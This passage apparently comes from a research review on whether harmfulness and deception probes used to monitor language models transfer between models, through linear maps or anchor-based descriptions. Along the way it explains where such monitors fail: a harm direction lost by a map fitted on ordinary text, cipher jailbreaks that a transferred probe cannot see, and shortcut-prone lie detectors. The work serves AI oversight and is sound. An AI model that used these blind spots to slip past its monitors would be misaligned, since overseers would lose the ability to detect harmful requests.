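An accurate probe shows that a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, but this separation may have little effect on the neighbour lists. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.982 means that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are about three standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If activations vary equally along 50 directions, including this one, and distances are measured in standard deviations, the average squared distance is 100 between two harmful prompts and 109 between a harmful and a harmless one. Individual squared distances vary by about 20 around those averages, which is enough to obscure the difference of 9.

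In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, roughly four fifths of the 1% of prompts nearest to a typical harmful prompt would be harmful, and the rest harmless. So two models could both allow a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts very accurately, even if neither keeps harmful prompts in a separate neighbourhood. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for more of the variation, the nearest-neighbour lists are less mixed.

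Harmfulness seems to account for more of the variation in activations in some models than in others. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) plotted harmful and harmless prompts along the two directions in which their activations varied most. The harmful prompts separated clearly from the harmless ones in Llama models, but less clearly in Gemma-7B. In a Llama model, a harmful prompt might therefore have only harmful neighbours, while in Gemma-7B its neighbours might include harmless prompts on the same subject. The two models would then share few neighbours for that prompt, even though a probe might detect harmfulness in both.

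The evidence favours the first prediction in a limited sense. Models from several families, including some with no safety training, represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Whether this raises neighbour agreement depends on how large the difference is in each model. The tests mostly used blunt English instructions. Llorente-Saguer did not test disguised requests or long conversations, and he expects adversarial prompts to be the most likely weakness.

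### The same model before and after safety training

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version shows what later training changes, since the tuned version starts from the base model's weights. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow a chat format and to be helpful, so the changes are not all due to safety training.

Llorente-Saguer took the harm direction from each base model and applied it unchanged to the instruction-tuned version. The table shows how far the direction had turned and what share of harmful prompts each direction detected, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

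| Family | Angle between the two directions | Caught with the base model's direction | Caught with the tuned model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 18% | 75% |

Two unrelated directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. Directions 39° apart therefore still have a lot in common, while at 73° little of the original direction is left. The old direction remained useful in three model families but failed in Gemma-3, although a new direction fitted to the tuned model worked well there.

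That failure was much less visible in the AUROC, which was still 0.922 for Gemma-3 with the old direction. But if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain 100 harmful requests. With about 1,000 false alarms, a monitor using the old direction would catch about 18 of them, while one using the tuned model's own direction would catch 75.

The angles don't show whether the prompts' neighbours changed. Every prompt would have kept its neighbours if tuning had rotated all of Gemma-3's activations together, but many neighbour lists would have changed if it had moved harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Computing neighbour overlap between the two versions, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, would distinguish these cases.

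*Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned models on questions about gender, religion, nationality and race. Tuning left the models' overall arrangement of these questions largely intact. CKA between matching layers was at least 0.97 for Llama and Gemma 3 models and averaged above 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B, even where the models' answers had changed a lot. These questions are sensitive but are not harmful requests, and CKA can stay high even when a question's nearest neighbours change.

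A small amount of training can change how a model represents harmful prompts while barely changing how it represents harmless ones. The main purpose of *AnchorRep* was to build a defence that works this way. Wertheizer and colleagues used 30 harmful prompts to train a model to represent such prompts differently from a second model, and penalised changes to the trained model's activations on harmless text. In one pair of models, CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts and changed by 0.01 on harmless ones.

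This supports the listener's objection that Angell and colleagues had measured similarity only on ordinary prompts, since a score from those prompts would have shown almost none of the change. But the researchers produced the change deliberately, and ordinary safety training does not aim to produce it.

One of their test runs was somewhat closer to ordinary safety training. It kept the part of the training that moves harmful prompts towards refusal but left out the part that pushes the two models apart. Afterwards, CKA between Mistral-7B and a Qwen model was 0.58 on harmful prompts, 0.75 on borderline ones and 0.96 on harmless ones. We would expect this ordering if refusal training made models less alike on harmful requests, but some or all of the gap may have existed before the training. The scores are also uncalibrated.

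*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses CKA and RSA on harmful prompts to compare safety-trained Qwen and Llama models with versions of the same models after further training or editing undid their safeguards. Because each model is compared only with altered versions of itself, the results can show how much a model changed but not whether two developers' models agree.

### Dangerous-capability questions and filtered training data

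Dangerous-capability questions, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, can read like textbook exercises, whereas most of the harmful prompts in these experiments openly ask for something wrong. A direction that separates "write a phishing email" from "write a birthday card" may therefore not separate dangerous microbiology questions from harmless ones.

Models from different developers may also have been trained on different text about these subjects. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of the training text to keep the model from learning it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with and without such a filter. If training data drives agreement on familiar inputs, as the experiments on molecules suggest, a filtered and an unfiltered model should differ most on the subjects that the filter removed. This is an inference, because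 no published study appears to have measured neighbours in this region.

The table sets out what we might expect for different pairs of models.

| Models with filtered training data | Agreement on the broad subject | Agreement on which dangerous questions are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | High | About the same as for other specialist text |
| One of the two | High | Low |
| Both | High | Low if each fills the gap in its own way, high if both represent little beyond the wording |

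Models trained with and without a filter for hazardous details should still broadly agree in every case, because the filter leaves plenty of ordinary biology in the training data. Both would still place a question about a virus near other questions about viruses. They are less likely to agree on finer groupings. An unfiltered model might group dangerous questions by laboratory technique, while a filtered model that has never read about those techniques might group them by organism name.

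High agreement between two filtered models could be due to collapse, in which case a transferred probe would be as useless as in the liquids and gases example.

A monitor's failure to catch a dangerous request matters less if the model doesn't know the answer. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model that can search the web or read a user's documents still needs a monitor. Using a probe trained on an unfiltered model to monitor a filtered one would be risky, because the probe may rely on distinctions that the filtered model never learned.

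The closest direct evidence comes from the opposite intervention, adding harmful material. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes. One model in each pair was first exposed to harmful data, and then both received the same safety training. To see what each model represented internally, the researchers translated its activations into text, which judges rated without knowing which model it came from. The judges looked for harmful goals and methods, as distinct from signs that the model had recognised a hazard.

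Models with the earlier exposure generally kept a larger number of hazardous concepts accessible, and the difference was greatest in the middle and later layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that training history remains detectable inside models that behave the same way. Two models that refuse the same question may therefore represent it differently, so identical refusals are not evidence that a probe trained on one model will work on the other.

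The study covers one older family of models and measures which concepts are present rather than which prompts are neighbours. It also compares models with and without extra harmful training, and adding that training may have a different effect from removing a subject from the original training text.

The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* would allow a more direct test. A researcher could mix a set of hazardous biology questions with harmless questions about the same organisms and techniques, then measure neighbour overlap between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. Repeating the measurement on chemistry or history questions, which the filter should barely affect, would show how much the two models differ for other reasons. If overlap were lower only for the hazardous biology questions, the missing training text would be the likely cause.

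## Whether a map between models fitted on ordinary text holds on unusual inputs

To reuse an old probe on a new model, a safety team has to convert the new model's activations into inputs the probe can use. The easiest way is to fit a map on ordinary text, which is plentiful and needs no labels. In the few published tests, classifiers used with such maps kept much of their accuracy on text that differed from the fitting data, but also lost a good deal of it. None of those tests included jailbreaks aimed at getting harmful answers.

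### Two ways for a transferred probe to fail

Call the old model A and the new one B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a few thousand ordinary prompts through both models and record the activations x_A and x_B for each prompt.
2. Fit a matrix W that turns x_B into a close approximation of x_A. The usual method, least squares, minimises the total squared distance between W x_B and x_A.
3. For a new prompt, run only model B and compute W x_B.
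4. Apply A's probe, with weights w, to get the score w·(W x_B), and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.

Let y be the score that a perfect probe would give, such as 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The error on a new prompt then splits into two parts:

w·(W x_B) − y = (w·x_A − y) + w·(W x_B − x_A)

The first part is the probe's own error, which a better map can't remove because the probe would make the same mistake on model A. The second part is the map's error along w. Map errors orthogonal to w don't change the score, however large they are.

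As a small example, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first depends on the prompt's subject and the second rises with its harmfulness. The probe uses only the second number, so w = (0, 1), and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The map is fitted on the first three prompts in the table.

| Prompt | x_B | x_A | W x_B | Score on A | Transferred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | (1, 0) | (2.2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
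| Birthday card | (2, 0) | (3.9, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tax question | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Poem in Old Norse | (4, 0) | (5, 0) | (8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous pathogen question | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Fitted by least squares to the first three prompts, the map doubles B's first number. B's second number is zero in all three, so they don't determine its weight, and standard fitting methods set it to zero. The map is off by 3 on the Norse poem, but this doesn't affect the score. It is off by only 1 on the pathogen question, but that error lies entirely along w, so the monitor fails to flag the question. The probe's own error there is 1 − 1 = 0, and the map's error is 0 − 1 = −1.

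If prompts like the pathogen question are rare, the map could fail on them and still have a low average error, just as two models can have a high average neighbour score and still disagree on a few inputs.

The two errors also require different data to measure. The probe's error can be measured without model B, but only with labelled prompts. Measuring the map's error requires both models but no labels, because it only involves comparing two scores for the same prompt.

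### Maps fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested how well a map between text-embedding models works on text from outside its fitting data. For each of four benchmarks, they trained a classifier on model A's vectors, fitted a map from model B's vectors to model A's on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and applied the classifier to B's mapped vectors. They then added 128 examples from the benchmark to the fitting data and refitted the map.

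The table averages their results over three pairs of models.

| Benchmark | Task | A's own accuracy | General map | General map plus 128 examples | New classifier from 128 labelled examples | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Type of question | 96% | 61% | 84% | 81% | 17% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 68% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 33% |
| DBpedia | Encyclopaedia category | 99% | 67% | 95% | 85% | 7% |
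| AG News | News topic | 93% | 79% | 89% | 87% | 25% |

The first column of accuracies reflects the classifier's own error, and the drop to the next column comes from the map. Calculated from unrounded figures, that drop ranges from 12.6 percentage points on MNLI to 35.6 on TREC. Gorbett and Jana write that the general map recovers most of the full accuracy, which seems to overstate the result for TREC. Accuracy also varied between pairs of models. On DBpedia, accuracy with the general map was 54% for one pair and 80% for another.

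Adding 128 examples closed between half and nine tenths of the gap. This is encouraging for safety teams because fitting a map doesn't require labels. A team could collect 128 prompts about dangerous pathogens without having to agree on which are harmful. However, a new classifier trained on 128 labeled examples did nearly as well on TREC and AG News.

All four targets are standard benchmarks of mostly fluent English. A microbiology question may be closer to Wikipedia than a TREC question is, and a jailbreak written in cipher is probably much further away. The results therefore show that a general map can reduce a classifier's accuracy by a third on ordinary text, but they don't show how well the map works on adversarial prompts.

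Gorbett and Jana also tested whether a mapped classifier can still distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. They fitted the map on a benchmark's text, then used the classifier's confidence to separate that text from another collection. With DBpedia as the familiar text, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 for every pair of models. With TREC, it fell from 0.954 to 0.802 for one pair and rose from 0.738 to 0.916 for another, although accuracy on TREC itself fell by 2 points or less for both pairs. So a map can preserve a classifier's answers on familiar text but change its confidence on unfamiliar text.

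In another experiment, they mapped one language model's activations to another's and used the second model's output layer to turn the result into text. This worked only with activations from the last one or two layers, and maps between earlier layers gave 0% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The result doesn't show that safety probes, which often read middle layers, can't transfer between models. An output layer is trained on activations from the end of the network, so it may decode even its own model's middle layers poorly.

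### Carrying a safety direction on benign prompts

Most earlier experiments with maps between language models used them to transfer steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) found that a linear map between models generalised across concepts and that vectors from weaker models could steer stronger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a least-squares map to transfer vectors between models, including one that reduces toxic output.

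There are fewer results for probes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The transferred probes' average accuracy over eight classification datasets was about the same as that of probes trained directly on the larger model.

Studies fit their maps on different data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) notes that another group fitted its map on the same data it used to find the steering vectors. Such a map is fitted on examples of the property it has to transfer, so its success would provide little evidence about maps fitted on ordinary text.

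Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, came closer to the question by keeping harmful prompts out of the fitting data. They studied tool calls, in which a model asks to run an outside function such as a database search. In each of three small models, they found a direction associated with unsafe calls. They then mapped it to a larger model from the same family:

1. Run 1,024 benign tool-use prompts through both models.
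2. In each model, find the 256 directions along which the activations for these prompts vary most.
3. Fit a linear map between the two sets of directions.
4. Apply the map to the small model's unsafe-call direction and rescale the result to unit length.

The result was tested on 40 harmful scenarios, such as a request to screen out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, in five languages. Adding the direction should make unsafe calls more common. The table shows the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

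| Models | Share of the direction that the map can carry | Map error on new benign prompts (0 is perfect) | Small model, own direction | Large model, mapped direction | Large model, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 24% | 0.33 | +77 | +76 | +1 |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | 59% | 0.25 | +6 | +4 | +7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 42% | 0.60 | +20 | +28 | +77 |

Subtracting the mapped direction, the use that matters for safety, lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 8 percentage points in the larger Ministral model and 35 in the larger Llama model. The Qwen models made too few unsafe calls to test this.

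The second column is the most relevant to probes. It gives the share of the safety direction's squared length that lies within the 256 main directions of the benign activations. The map discards the rest, as the map in the pathogen example discarded B's second number. Bonás and colleagues measured a share of 42% in the smaller Llama model, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. A random direction would keep about 6% (256/4,096), so benign prompts cover part of the safety direction.

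The loss may matter more for a probe than for a steering vector. Rescaling restores a steering vector to full length, and the surviving part may be enough to change behaviour. But if a probe separates two prompts only along the discarded part, both prompts get the same score after mapping, and rescaling cannot separate them. A probe could still work well if harmful and harmless prompts also differ along the surviving part.

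Several features of the experiment make its success hard to interpret. Bonás and colleagues used harmful requests to choose how strongly to apply each direction in the larger model. The strengths differed between models, so the effects can't be compared directly. In the larger Llama model, a direction computed from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 47 points, more than the mapped direction did. Estimates of the 35-point reduction range from 12 to 39 points, depending on which AI judge scored the responses. The benign prompts were also tool-use prompts, so their format was closer to that of the harmful prompts than Wikipedia text would be.

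### Describing a prompt by its similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a method that needs no fitted map. They choose a set of K reference inputs, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe any new input x by its similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)]

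Here, cos is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. The description has K numbers whatever the model's width, and each position refers to the same anchor in every model. A probe trained on A's descriptions therefore works directly on B's.

This method depends on neighbourhoods more directly than a linear map does. If the anchors closest to a prompt differ between two models, the prompt's descriptions differ too. A linear map can correct some of these differences. For example, suppose models A and B each represent an input with two numbers, and B is a copy of A except that the first number is ten times larger. A prompt at (1, 1) in A has a cosine of 0.71 with each of two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In B, the same prompt is at (10, 1) and its cosines with the anchors are 1.00 and 0.10. A linear map that divides the first number by ten would undo the change exactly, but a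 probe that reads the cosines gets different values for the same prompt.

The method depends on both which anchors are closest and how close they are. This makes it more demanding than the mutual kNN score, because models agree less on distances than on which neighbours are nearest.

Anchors drawn from ordinary text may describe an unusual prompt poorly. The prompt's activation is the sum of a part that some combination of the anchors could produce and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part affects the description only by shrinking every cosine by the same factor. An everyday prompt might have cosines of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 with three anchors, or angles of 37°, 73° and 84°. An unusual prompt with cosines a tenth as large would have angles of 85°, 88° and 89°. These angles are so close that a difference of two degrees between the models would be enough to change which anchors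 rank as nearer.

If a dangerous prompt and a harmless one differ only in directions at right angles to the anchors, they may get identical descriptions. Two models would then agree perfectly about both prompts, but no probe using these descriptions could tell the prompts apart. This is similar to collapse, except that the descriptions leave out information the models may still have.

Anchors don't have to come from the data a probe will be used on. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that out-of-distribution anchors can connect models across datasets. But Moschella and colleagues say more research is needed on the link between the choice of anchors and how much the descriptions can express.

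### Safety probes moved between models with anchors

The largest test of this method on safety data is *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). It covered six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety collection, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains conversations with real users. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the probes learned to predict this label from activations recorded during the answer. The descriptions used the angles to 600 anchors, measured over all of a model's layers at once.

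Bakker and Louizos also tested each probe on the collection it hadn't been trained on, so we can compare how much performance drops when the data changes with how much it drops when the model changes. The table gives the AUROC. For the last column, they chose the source model whose probe had worked best on the other available models.

| Training data | Test data | Model's own probe | Average probe from another model | Chosen probe from another model |
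|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | 0.702 | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat | BeaverTails | 0.855 | 0.758 | 0.796 |

On Toxic-chat, training the probe on a different dataset reduced the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.702. Also using another model's probe reduced it further, to 0.643. About three quarters of the total drop therefore came from the probe failing on unfamiliar data. On BeaverTails, the two changes contributed about equally.

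Moving probes between models did not become consistently harder when the training data was mismatched. On Toxic-chat, probes from other models kept 84% of the above-chance AUROC with matched training data and 71% with mismatched data. On BeaverTails, they kept 69% with matched data and 73% with mismatched data. This is only a rough version of the error split, because each model wrote its own answers, so the probes on A and B were applied to different texts.

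Using a probe from another model reduces detection more than the drop in AUROC suggests. With false alarms on 10% of safe answers, a model's own probe caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails, while the average probe from another model caught 55%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 48%. The gap would probably be larger for a monitor that must raise far fewer false alarms.

Results on models from new families were mixed. On Toxic-chat, the chosen probe scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.896 for a probe trained on that model. The gap was much larger on Gemma-3-12B, at 0.726 compared with 0.869. On GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen probe scored only 0.669, but a probe trained on that model scored only 0.731, so most of the shortfall did not come from the transfer. The BeaverTails results for these models are very uncertain because the models gave unsafe answers to only 1% to 5% of the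 prompts.

Bakker and Louizos also found a case in which transfer failed even though the new model contained the information. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B could predict whether the model's answers to mathematics problems would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.785. Probes transferred from other models scored 0.524, barely better than guessing.

One check tested how similarly models arrange safety-related prompts. For several pairs of models, the researchers hid the identities of the 600 anchors and tried to match the two sets using only the distances between anchors within each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, so the models agree a good deal on how these prompts relate to one another. But the result is for each collection as a whole, with no separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts.

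The anchors were the probes' own training prompts, so they came from the safety collections, not ordinary text. How well they covered the test data may still have affected accuracy. Toxic-chat answers were slightly further from the nearest BeaverTails anchor (69°) than BeaverTails answers were from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor (68°), and the probes lost more accuracy on Toxic-chat. Across all the tests, this distance was only moderately related to accuracy.

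With anchors mixed from both collections, probes trained on BeaverTails and moved to another model caught 36% of unsafe Toxic-chat answers, up from 25%, again with 10% false alarms. But the average AUROC over the two directions fell from 0.750 to 0.704. Adding anchors that resemble the expected attacks is worth trying, but it isn't a reliable fix.

### Neutral anchors and a probe for lies

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used 48 neutral prompts as anchors. He described activations from three small models by their similarity to these prompts and trained probes to detect when a model was lying about simple facts. The models lied because they were instructed to, in either a role-play or a bluffing game.

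| What changed between training and testing | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Type of lie | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.821 |

Neutral anchors can evidently carry information about something they don't contain. This may be partly because Nyoma rescaled each number in the descriptions separately for each model, which made small but consistent differences in similarity large enough for the probe to use. As with the safety probes, performance fell more when the kind of input changed than when the model changed.

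The evidence is weak, however. The comparison across families used only 24 facts, and the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with a few words of filler, probes still transferred well between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. But the Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero, meaning the probe ranked nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on prompt length or whether Phi-3 reacts unusually to the filler.

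Deception probes can also fail when the wording changes slightly, even within a single model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns against using probes trained only on neutrally worded examples, because they learn shortcuts that fail under trivial changes. Adding training examples in four other styles produced probes that also worked on styles not used in training. Even a perfect map between models would transfer the shortcuts, so it makes sense to fix the probe before improving the map.

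### Testing the map on jailbreaks

*The Model's Tell* (2026) tests a detector for adversarial prompts that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The detector adds a fixed piece of text to the prompt and reads the resulting pattern of probabilities. Detectors trained on one model worked well on several others from the same family, and many kept substantial accuracy across families. But because they use probabilities rather than activations, they need no map between models, so their success doesn't show whether a map would hold on such attacks.

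A team that still has the old model can measure the map's error on jailbreaks by running, say, 200 unlabelled ones through both models and computing the error in each one's score, w·(W x_B − x_A). If harmful prompts score about 1 on the old model and harmless ones about 0, an error of −0.1 would rarely matter, but an error of −0.6 would push a typical harmful prompt below a threshold of 0.5. The team should check each type of jailbreak separately, since a map could work on role-play prompts and fail on ciphers.

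If the error is large, the team could add jailbreaks to the fitting data, as Gorbett and Jana did with their 128 examples, and measure the error again on types of jailbreak left out of that data. Testing on new prompts from the same templates as the added jailbreaks would show only that the map had learned those templates.

The monitor can also miss a jailbreak on which the map has no error. If the jailbreak is written in a cipher that only the new model can decode, a perfect map would reproduce the old model's activations, which lack information about the harm. The team would then need to train a new probe on the new model's activations.
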